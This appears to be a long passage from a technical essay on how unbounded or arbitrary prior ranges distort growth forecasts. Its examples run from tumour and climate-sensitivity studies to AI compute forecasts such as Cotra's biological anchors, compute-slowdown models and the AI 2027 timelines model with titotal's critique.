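Without an upper bound on the prior, there may be no valid posterior. A log-uniform prior gives every order of magnitude the same weight, and a flat likelihood leaves those weights equal. With no upper bound, there are infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the total weight is infinite and can't be rescaled to one. Such a posterior is called improper, and it has no median. If a computer program returns one anyway, the value depends on where the program's search stopped.

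The prior density is proportional to 1/K, and as K increases, the likelihood approaches a constant c, the likelihood of purely exponential growth. The integral of c/K keeps increasing with the logarithm of the upper limit. A uniform prior makes the problem worse because the integral increases in proportion to the upper limit.

Even a clear bend in the curve doesn't strictly solve this. Because the data are noisy, exponential growth always keeps a small likelihood, and a small constant over an infinite range still adds up to infinity. A year after the inflection point, with a known growth rate, that constant is about one 16-millionth of the peak likelihood. Any reasonable upper bound would then have a negligible effect on the answer, but the forecaster would still need one, or a prior that tapers off by itself at large scales.

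A lognormal prior and a density proportional to 1/K², where K is the ceiling, both fall off fast enough to give valid posteriors. With early data, however, the upper part of the posterior still comes from the prior. For example, the 1/K² density always puts the median ceiling at twice the level that growth has reached.

Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the present level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point also stayed close to the date of each forecast until the actual inflection point arrived. They recommend treating early ceiling estimates as lower bounds, unless there is reason to think growth begins to slow at a low level. Such an estimate would be weak evidence that AI progress is about to level off, which is relevant to the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons in February 2026.

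### When a wrong ceiling becomes visible

A forecaster finds out that an assumed ceiling is too low if growth passes it. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the true number was at least ten times higher. Forecasts of peak oil have failed similarly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising.

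With noisy data, the error can take a while to show. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at a known rate, but the forecaster assumes a ceiling. When the quantity reaches that ceiling, the logistic curve predicts half that level, which is only one doubling too low. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier table, with the roles of the two curves reversed. The data favour unlimited growth by 3.2 to 1 at that point, and by 170 to 1 six months later, when the quantity is 2.8 times the ceiling. The forecaster then knows that the ceiling was wrong, but not by how much. Raising it just enough to fit the latest data is likely to repeat the mistake, and the long series of failed peak-oil predictions suggests how often that can happen.

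If the assumed ceiling is too low but still far above the current level, the forecaster cannot detect the error from the data. Suppose the forecaster allows ceilings up to 10²⁹ FLOP, the true ceiling is 10³¹, and growth has reached 10²⁷. A ceiling of 10²⁹ would have lowered the current level by 1%, and would lower it by about 5% after another year of fivefold growth. After five years, however, compute would reach 2.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 24 times the highest level the forecaster had allowed. Forecasts that assume a limit to the efficiency of AI software can have the same problem.

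A growth-rate range that is too narrow is easier to detect than a ceiling range that is too narrow, because the error adds up from the first month. If the ceiling range is too narrow, the forecast can match the data for years and then fail within a few months, so a good record of past forecasts is little evidence that the ceiling range is right.

Once growth has visibly slowed, a forecaster who knows what shape the slowdown takes can identify the ceiling, and further data can correct a soft prior on it. A logistic curve is symmetric around its inflection point, so a forecaster who sees the first half can infer the second. Other S-shaped curves can be asymmetric, and Sandberg and colleagues plot several that are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights.

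Some growth curves are exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Something similar could happen when a new technology spreads. If only enthusiasts adopt it early and other people behave differently, the early data contain no information about how many people will eventually adopt it. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but only because choosing that curve assumes the missing information.

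Sometimes there is independent evidence for a ceiling. For instance, a disease can't infect more people than there are in the population. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that logistic forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, but they point out that the rule is safe to use only if the ceiling is known from some other source.

### Tests on cells and tumours

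Biologists have studied this problem closely because they can repeat an experiment and run it for longer. *Optimal quantification of contact inhibition in cell populations* (Warne, Baker and Simpson, 2017) examines a standard laboratory test in which researchers spread cells thinly on a surface and measure their density once, usually within 24 hours. Its calculations use measurements of prostate cancer cells, which start at about 16% of the maximum density and at first double every 13 hours. After 24 hours the density is 39% of the maximum. The inflection point comes at about 33 hours, after the usual test has ended.

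A ceiling 20% higher or lower would change the density at 24 hours by only 5–7%, which is less than the assumed measurement error of about 13%. The probability distribution for the ceiling is therefore almost flat at 24 hours, and it narrows in longer experiments. Taking more measurements helps less than running the experiment longer. In experiments shorter than 12 hours, even 16 times as many measurements left an unacceptable uncertainty.

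Warne and colleagues also found that waiting to measure growth later may not be enough to determine the ceiling if the starting level is uncertain. When the starting density had an error of about a third, a single measurement at 48 hours left a wide range of ceilings almost equally probable, even though growth had passed the inflection point.

Their prior for the ceiling is uniform up to a maximum that they say could be arbitrarily large, but they calculate the uncertainty by integrating only up to 2.5 times the true ceiling. For the short experiments, where the density is nearly flat, that limit largely determines the calculated uncertainty. They acknowledge that without bounds the posterior may not be a valid probability distribution. The comparison between short and long experiments still holds, but the size of the uncertainty in the short ones depends partly on the limit they chose.

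*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reaches the same conclusion without using a prior. The study simulates 22 observations from the first five days of growth of spheroids, which are small balls of tumour cells, and finds how well the model can fit them for each possible maximum size. The maximum size is "one-sided identifiable", meaning that it must be greater than the sizes observed but the data don't give it an upper limit. Only the growth rate can be bounded both above and below.

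In *A closer look at parameter identifiability*, Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues (2023) fitted five growth models, four of which have a ceiling, to data from real tumours in ten mice. Researchers had injected each mouse with a million lung cancer cells and measured the tumours for up to 22 days. The study compared uniform with log-uniform priors. Both priors had an upper limit of 10⁶ mm³, more than 600 times the largest volume the experiment allowed.

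The data gave a clear lower limit for the ceiling but generally no upper limit, so the upper part of the posterior changed with the prior. The uniform prior gave fatter upper tails than the log-uniform one. The best-fitting ceiling also depended on the shape of the growth curve, varying from about 1,000 to 10,000 mm³ across the shapes tested, although the curves fitted almost equally well.

The mouse data also show how missing measurements can make growth appear to slow more than it has. For ethical reasons, the researchers killed each mouse when its tumour reached 1,500 mm³, so the measurements from the last few days came only from the mice with the slowest-growing tumours. An analysis that ignores the missing mice puts the ceiling too low. When Porthiyas and colleagues accounted for the missing tumours having exceeded 1,500 mm³, the estimated ceiling rose. In that analysis, the log-uniform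 prior generally gave posteriors with better-defined limits on both sides. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by leaving out systems that are too capable for the available tests to measure.

A wrong assumption about how growth slows can even bias the estimated growth rate. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) tests this with simulated populations whose true growth rate is 1 per day but whose growth doesn't slow in the way the logistic model assumes. With more data, the logistic model's estimates settled on wrong values that depended on the starting conditions. Their 95% credible intervals were narrower than 1% of the estimate and excluded the true rate. A more flexible model, which estimated the form of the slowdown from the data, gave wider intervals that all contained the true rate.

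### The upper cut-off in climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Observations can provide a fairly direct estimate of the feedback parameter λ, which describes how strongly the planet's radiation balance responds to warming. The sensitivity S is about 3.7 ÷ λ, so it is very large when λ is close to zero. If the measurement error is large enough that λ could be zero, arbitrarily high values of S are compatible with the data, and the likelihood levels off at a small positive value as S increases.

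A uniform prior on S with no upper bound therefore gives an improper posterior. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, report that researchers have generally masked the problem by cutting the prior off, most often at 10 °C, and that this bound is hard to justify. They recalculated estimates from three kinds of evidence, using three priors for each. These are the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, in °C:

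| Evidence | Uniform on S, up to 10 °C | Half-Cauchy on S | Uniform on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 1.0–3.8 | 0.5–3.0 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.1–5.0 | 1.0–3.1 |
| Year-to-year variation | 1.2–6.9 | 1.2–5.2 | 1.1–3.2 |

For the last two kinds of evidence, the lower ends agree to within 0.2 °C, while the upper ends differ by a factor of about two. The upper end of the first column also depends on the cut-off. With the same year-to-year data, raising the cut-off from 10 to 20 °C would move the 95th percentile from 6.9 to about 12 °C. Annan and Hargreaves note that this percentile would rise without limit as the cut-off rose.

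Some researchers defended the uniform prior as a neutral expression of ignorance. The blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) objects that the answer depends on which quantity is given the uniform prior, as it did with doubling times and growth rates. For example, if a quantity is measured once as 2 ± 0.5, a uniform prior on that quantity gives a 2.3% chance that it exceeds 3, while a uniform prior on its fourth power gives a 7.8% chance of the same event.

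The half-Cauchy prior in the table doesn't need the cut-off, because its density falls with the square of S at high values, so its total stays finite. Before any data are considered, it gives even odds that the sensitivity exceeds 5 °C. Annan and Hargreaves like its long tail but don't claim that everyone should adopt it, since the choice of prior is always subjective. They recommend that researchers state their priors and show how the results change under other priors.

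## Compute forecasts from biological anchors to present spending

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It based the forecast on the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used a very wide prior range for the compute requirement but single numbers for the growth rates, and the growth rates turned out to be the bigger problem.

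### The 2020 model

Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much compute training might take. Different ways of counting the computation that produced a brain give very different answers. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report lists six of these "biological anchors".

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
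| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with quick feedback in training | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

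"Horizon" here means how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. It ranges from about one second to a billion seconds of data, at the rate a human would process it. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

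To turn the requirement into dates, Cotra forecast what developers could afford:

- **Price.** One dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. This would double every 2.5 years, roughly in line with recent trends, and level off after a millionfold improvement.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a cap that Cotra based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
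- **Algorithms.** The compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra started from a study of image classifiers that found a halving time of 16 months, and lengthened it because progress on a narrow benchmark is probably easier.

Cotra estimated an 8% chance that enough compute to train transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

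A rough calculation shows where that date comes from. In 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. If the requirement halves every three years, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.35 a year. At that rate, the gap closes in 21 years, in 2046.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) defends the weighted average, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if the method behind the estimates has some connection to reality. Its main example is the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms. This is a fair objection to trusting the median. The tails don't cancel out either, because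 the evolution anchor and the 10% reserve keep a fifth of the probability at requirements that may never be affordable, which lowers the figure for 2100.

### The tournament's answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and leaves the compute requirement unchanged. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

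| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | 90% interval for that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Chance of enough compute by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 31% to 71% |
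| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 to after 2100 |

Cotra's doubling time for spending here covers 2025 to 2100, so it is longer than the initial two years. The doubling time of spending made the largest difference to the result, followed by the halving time of the price of compute. Many superforecasters estimated the cost of the largest training run at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, which, doubling every 8.4 years, reaches only about $300 million in 2050.

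The forecasters' median for the price of compute in 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% interval from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, Epoch AI had estimated that a dollar already bought more compute than the upper end of that interval. Hadshar reports that some forecasters had used outdated data and so predicted a future price higher than the current one.

This miss is less serious than it appears, because the interval describes uncertainty in the group's median. An individual forecaster's range for the price could have been much wider. Whether the forecast missed also depends on how one calculates the price. Epoch AI's own 2023 forecasting model used 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for large training runs in that year, which is inside the interval.

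The dates in the table come from putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, and they differ from the superforecasters' own views. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. The organisers defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, which may be a stricter test than Cotra's.

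### How fast compute has grown

The next table converts both forecasts to growth per year and compares them with Epoch AI's figures.

| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold | about 1.9-fold |
| Length of training runs | – | – | 1.4-fold |
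| Training compute | 1.7- to 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.0-fold |

The figures for compute per dollar and run length come directly from Epoch AI. Those for training compute and algorithms are second-hand, from Astral Codex Ten, and partly reflect companies' plans for the next few years. That may be why the training compute figure, 3.6, is lower than the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models since 2020. The spending figure is the least certain because it is calculated from the others, by dividing 3.6 by the growth in both compute per dollar and run length.

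Cotra's forecast for the price trend has held up well. If compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, the price of compute halves every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's interval for the halving time, 1.8 to 3.1 years, includes Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years but not the superforecasters' 4.1. However, the superforecasters forecast an average up to 2050, so they could still be right if the price falls more slowly in later years.

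Threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency halves the compute requirement every 7 or 8 months, which is well outside both Cotra's range and the superforecasters' interval. Astral Codex Ten considers underestimating algorithmic progress the main reason Cotra's dates were too late, and suggests that the image benchmark was misleading because it was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simple improvements. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input with the least research behind it.

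According to the same review, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 successor model, expected. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch AI's numbers, the median date in Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030. Forecasters still use effective compute to measure progress, including in the later AI Futures Model.

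The review also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra for using single values, the narrowest possible prior range, where distributions were needed. If Cotra had given a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency even a 10% chance, the forecast would have put much more probability on early dates.

An error in a starting level shifts forecast dates far less than an error in a growth rate. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) concluded that the 2020 figure for compute per dollar was nearly ten times too low, because of better chips, discounts for large buyers and more efficient use of hardware. With effective compute growing 2.35-fold a year, correcting this brings the dates forward by less than three years. But raising the growth rate to 10.7-fold cuts the time needed to close the gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude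 from 21 years to under 8.

Cotra's original forecast for 2025 was close. Its inputs implied a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, used 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck, because two later corrections to the inputs roughly cancel out. By 2022 Cotra thought compute would be much cheaper than the report had assumed and a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had also called $1 billion too high.

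The 2022 update moved Cotra's median date to 2040, mainly because Cotra had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work. A forecaster can therefore change the range for the final scale without new data on compute, just by reconsidering what AI at that scale must be able to do.

More recent compute forecasts also rely on ranges that the forecasters chose. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) predict that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They assume that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Past shares mostly lay between 10% and 50%, apart from 78% in 2018, which they treat as an outlier. They lowered the minimum to 5% because low values strongly affect the result.

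Kumar and Manning's treatment of growth is more questionable. They take a weighted average of two estimates for the growth of AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, which gives 4.1, and add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The higher estimate, which is the growth rate they found in the historical data, is more than four standard deviations from this average, so growth of 6.3-fold or more has a chance of less than one in 100,000. They do show results for other weightings, but their headline interval practically excludes one of the two estimates it is based on.

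### Bounding the compute requirement

Cotra's prior for the compute needed to train transformative AI is so wide that exceeding part of its range changes the forecast little. Five years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, but that anchor had only 5% of the weight. Removing it would raise the other anchors' probabilities by about a twentieth.

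A forecast based on a narrower range changes much more when developers fail at a given level of compute. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to each order of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and developers reach 10²⁷ without success. If the forecaster discards the values already passed and rescales the rest, three orders of magnitude remain, so the next factor of ten has a one-in-three chance of success. With an upper bound of 10³⁶, nine would remain and the chance would be one in nine.

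| Compute reached without success | Upper bound 10³⁰ | Upper bound 10³⁰, with 10% held back for higher values | Upper bound 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 10²⁷ | 33% | 27% | 11% |
| 10²⁸ | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 10²⁹ | 100% | 60% | 14% |

The table gives the chance of success within the next tenfold increase in compute. Each failure raises that chance, and with a hard upper bound it eventually reaches 100%. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. So if compute reaches 10²⁷ without success, the forecaster with the smaller upper bound is certain of success within the next 4.3 years, while the one with the larger upper bound gives it a one-in-three chance.

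As with the ceiling of a logistic curve, this certainty comes from the upper bound, not the data. Reserving 10% of the probability for higher values, as Cotra did, keeps the forecast from reaching 100%. But the chance still rises to 60% at 10²⁹, so a small reserve doesn't remove most of the effect.

### Discarding the values already passed

Discarding the values already passed and rescaling the rest is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a likelihood of zero below the present level and a constant likelihood above it. Both the zero and the constant can be disputed.

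A likelihood of zero below the present level assumes that success comes as soon as someone uses enough compute. In practice developers might need several attempts, or years of work on methods. Epoch AI's 2023 model allows for this by treating success as a random event whose rate rises with compute. If R is the requirement, defined as the scale at which success would take about a year on average, the chance of a year without success at scale C is

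exp(−(C ÷ R)^0.3)

The choice of 0.3 as the exponent determines how gradual the update is. A year without success still has a 37% probability if the requirement equals the present level, but only 2% if the requirement is a hundred times lower.

For the range from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰, one year at 10²⁷ without success gives these probabilities:

| Requirement | Discard and rescale | Gradual update |
|---|---|---|
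| Below 10²⁷ | 0% | 14% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 33% | 21% |
| 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 33% | 30% |
| 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 33% | 36% |

The gradual update keeps some probability on values already passed, and it takes more probability from values just above the present level than from distant ones. It does not change the hard upper bound.

It is less clear whether the likelihood should be constant above the present level. If developers observed only that 10²⁷ FLOP was not enough, that would give a forecaster no reason to favour a requirement of 10²⁸ over one of 10³⁰. But developers also see what the system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do. If it completes day-long tasks, a requirement of 10²⁸ looks more likely than if it struggles with tasks of a few minutes.

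Forecasters have the same disagreement when an argument rules out the top of a range. Suppose someone is convinced that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough. The argument probably works almost as well for eleven or ten, which suggests moving more probability towards low requirements than simple rescaling would. But a requirement only one or two orders of magnitude away might depend on an unexpected breakthrough, and the argument provides no evidence of one. Rescaling is a reasonable default for someone who knows only that a value has been ruled out, but it is an assumption about the likelihood, and a forecaster who has capability data should use the data instead.

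Even then, the data have to bear on the right quantity. The short-horizon anchor still seems possible, although Astral Codex Ten treats it as ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. The anchor's horizon concerns feedback during training and isn't the same as METR's time horizon. The anchor's median of 10³² FLOP is also about a thousand times the effective compute of Grok 4.

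### Limits on future compute

Caps on compute affect forecasts in the same way as a bound on the final scale. Some caps come from evidence independent of the growth trend, and others are guesses about where the trend will stop.

**Training time.** A developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start, so a shorter run that starts later can overtake it. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends on a fixed date then achieves effective compute proportional to

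L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With Epoch AI's estimates of 1.35-fold annual growth for hardware and threefold for algorithms, g is 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches the figure that Epoch AI publishes, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

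The argument for this cap doesn't rely on the trend in training time, but the length of the cap depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length for a training run would be about 12 months. Compute could keep growing after runs reached the cap. Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold, and developers could make up the difference with more chips.

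*Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers are spending more. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The last figure is out of reach, according to the post, unless AI first becomes a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped rising, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year as computing gets cheaper, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

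The arithmetic is correct, but commenters on the post question the 1.4. One starts from chip supply and expects production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

The size of national economies is independent evidence for some cap on spending, but it doesn't determine what share of output developers could spend. Cotra's 1% would be roughly $300 billion for the United States today. Epoch AI's 2023 model used a hundredfold range based largely on judgment, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single training run.

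**Electricity and chip factories.** A site can't use more electricity than its grid connection and generators supply, and factories can't make more chips than their equipment allows. Analysts can measure both limits independently of the compute trend. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year and the work chips do per unit of electricity grows 1.4-fold, a training system would need about 16 times as much electricity after three years. The same commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that AI uses only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. AI chip production can expand into the rest, but after that its growth depends on new factories. These limits can shift, because developers can spread a run over several sites and high prices encourage suppliers to build.

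**Data.** Analysts can also estimate the stock of human text independently. Many recent models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that these models may need about 240 tokens per active parameter for efficient training. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

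Data requirements grow only with the square root of compute, and developers can reuse text. In one experiment, repeating a dataset up to about five times was nearly as good as using new text. A commenter notes that the datasets had less than a trillion tokens, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Developers can also train on video, synthetic text or tasks with automatic grading. A shortage of text is therefore good evidence that developers will run out of one way to use compute, but weaker evidence for a cap on compute.

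The caps on technical progress have the least independent support. Cotra's limit of a millionfold fall in the price of compute was a judgment about technologies that didn't exist yet. Epoch AI took its limit on algorithmic gains, with a median of about five orders of magnitude, from a poll of its own staff. These limits have little effect on five-year forecasts, but they strongly affect the estimated chance that transformative AI never becomes affordable.

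### A compute slowdown and time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its effective training compute, and the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows horizon growth both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

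Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this implies a fixed ratio between the two:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, the doubling time of the horizon goes from 7 months to 14. The slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028*, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, would lengthen it to about 26 months.

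Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. In this forecast, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. OpenAI's projections end in 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth continues at the final year's rate, so the longest delays depend heavily on that assumption.

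To test the fixed ratio, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute along nearly straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. But the lines flattened slightly at the top, and including this flattening in the forecast increases the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Such a large change from a slight flattening suggests that the projected delays are very uncertain.

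The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI systems won't speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute.

METR's January 2026 figures are a more immediate problem for the fixed ratio, because the doubling time since 2024 was less than half the one for 2019–2025. If the ratio were fixed, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to more than thirtyfold a year, but Epoch AI's figures show no such increase. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, such as new training methods or the change in METR's task set. A compute slowdown could still delay later milestones, but a ratio estimated from 2019–2025 is a poor basis for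 predicting the length of the delay.

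## The AI 2027 and AI Futures timelines models

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems overtake human experts in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind its dates. The model predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The organisation replaced the model in December 2025 and revised the new one three times in 2026. Some of the changes came from new data, but many came from the forecasters choosing different ranges or equations.

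### The April 2025 model

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's 80% time horizons. These are the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
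| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5-fold (2.5 to 40) | 5.5-fold (2 to 20) |

The horizons are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours per year. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet both forecasters got a median date of 2027.

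Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal prior for the doubling time, weighing METR's long-run figure of 7 months against 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. Their prior implies about a 22% chance that the doubling time is 7 months or longer, and its 80% interval includes every estimate METR has published since.

The AI 2027 timelines model tightly restricts the shape of growth. If doublings get faster, each takes exactly 10% less time than the one before, and if they get slower, each takes exactly 10% more. The prior gives no probability to smaller changes or to stronger acceleration.

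The model also assumes that AI systems increasingly help with AI research. In March 2025 this help made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without it, and the multiplier rises to 8.5 or 5.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, and compute, which AI help doesn't affect, accounts for the other half. Because the multiplier rises, progress speeds up in calendar time even in the runs with a constant doubling time.

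### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

Leave the research help aside for a moment. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction d of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T = T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

When d is below 1, all the remaining doublings together take a finite time, T ÷ (1 − d), which is 10T at d = 0.9 and 12.5T at d = 0.92. At d = 1, the total has no limit. If T is 4.5 months and d is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

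The table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to various horizons when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| d | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years | Any horizon at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.92 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 8.7 years | never |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years | 14 years | 30 years | never |

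Lifland's interval for the required horizon runs from 1 month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. The forecast dates for reaching the two ends are five years apart at d = 1 and one year apart at d = 0.9. A forecaster who fixes d at 0.9 can be extremely unsure of the required horizon and still be fairly sure of the date.

A value of d below 1 sets a hard upper bound on the forecast date, because once T and d are set, the curve reaches every horizon, however demanding, before a fixed limit. Early measurements provide little evidence about whether that bound is right. After one year, the curve with d = 0.9 has doubled 2.9 times and the plain exponential 2.7 times, a difference well within the measurement error.

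### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the sum's limit depends on T and d but not on the present horizon, so AI systems limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as systems that can do 15-minute tasks. One reader had run the simulation with the 15-nanosecond horizon, and the most likely year for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

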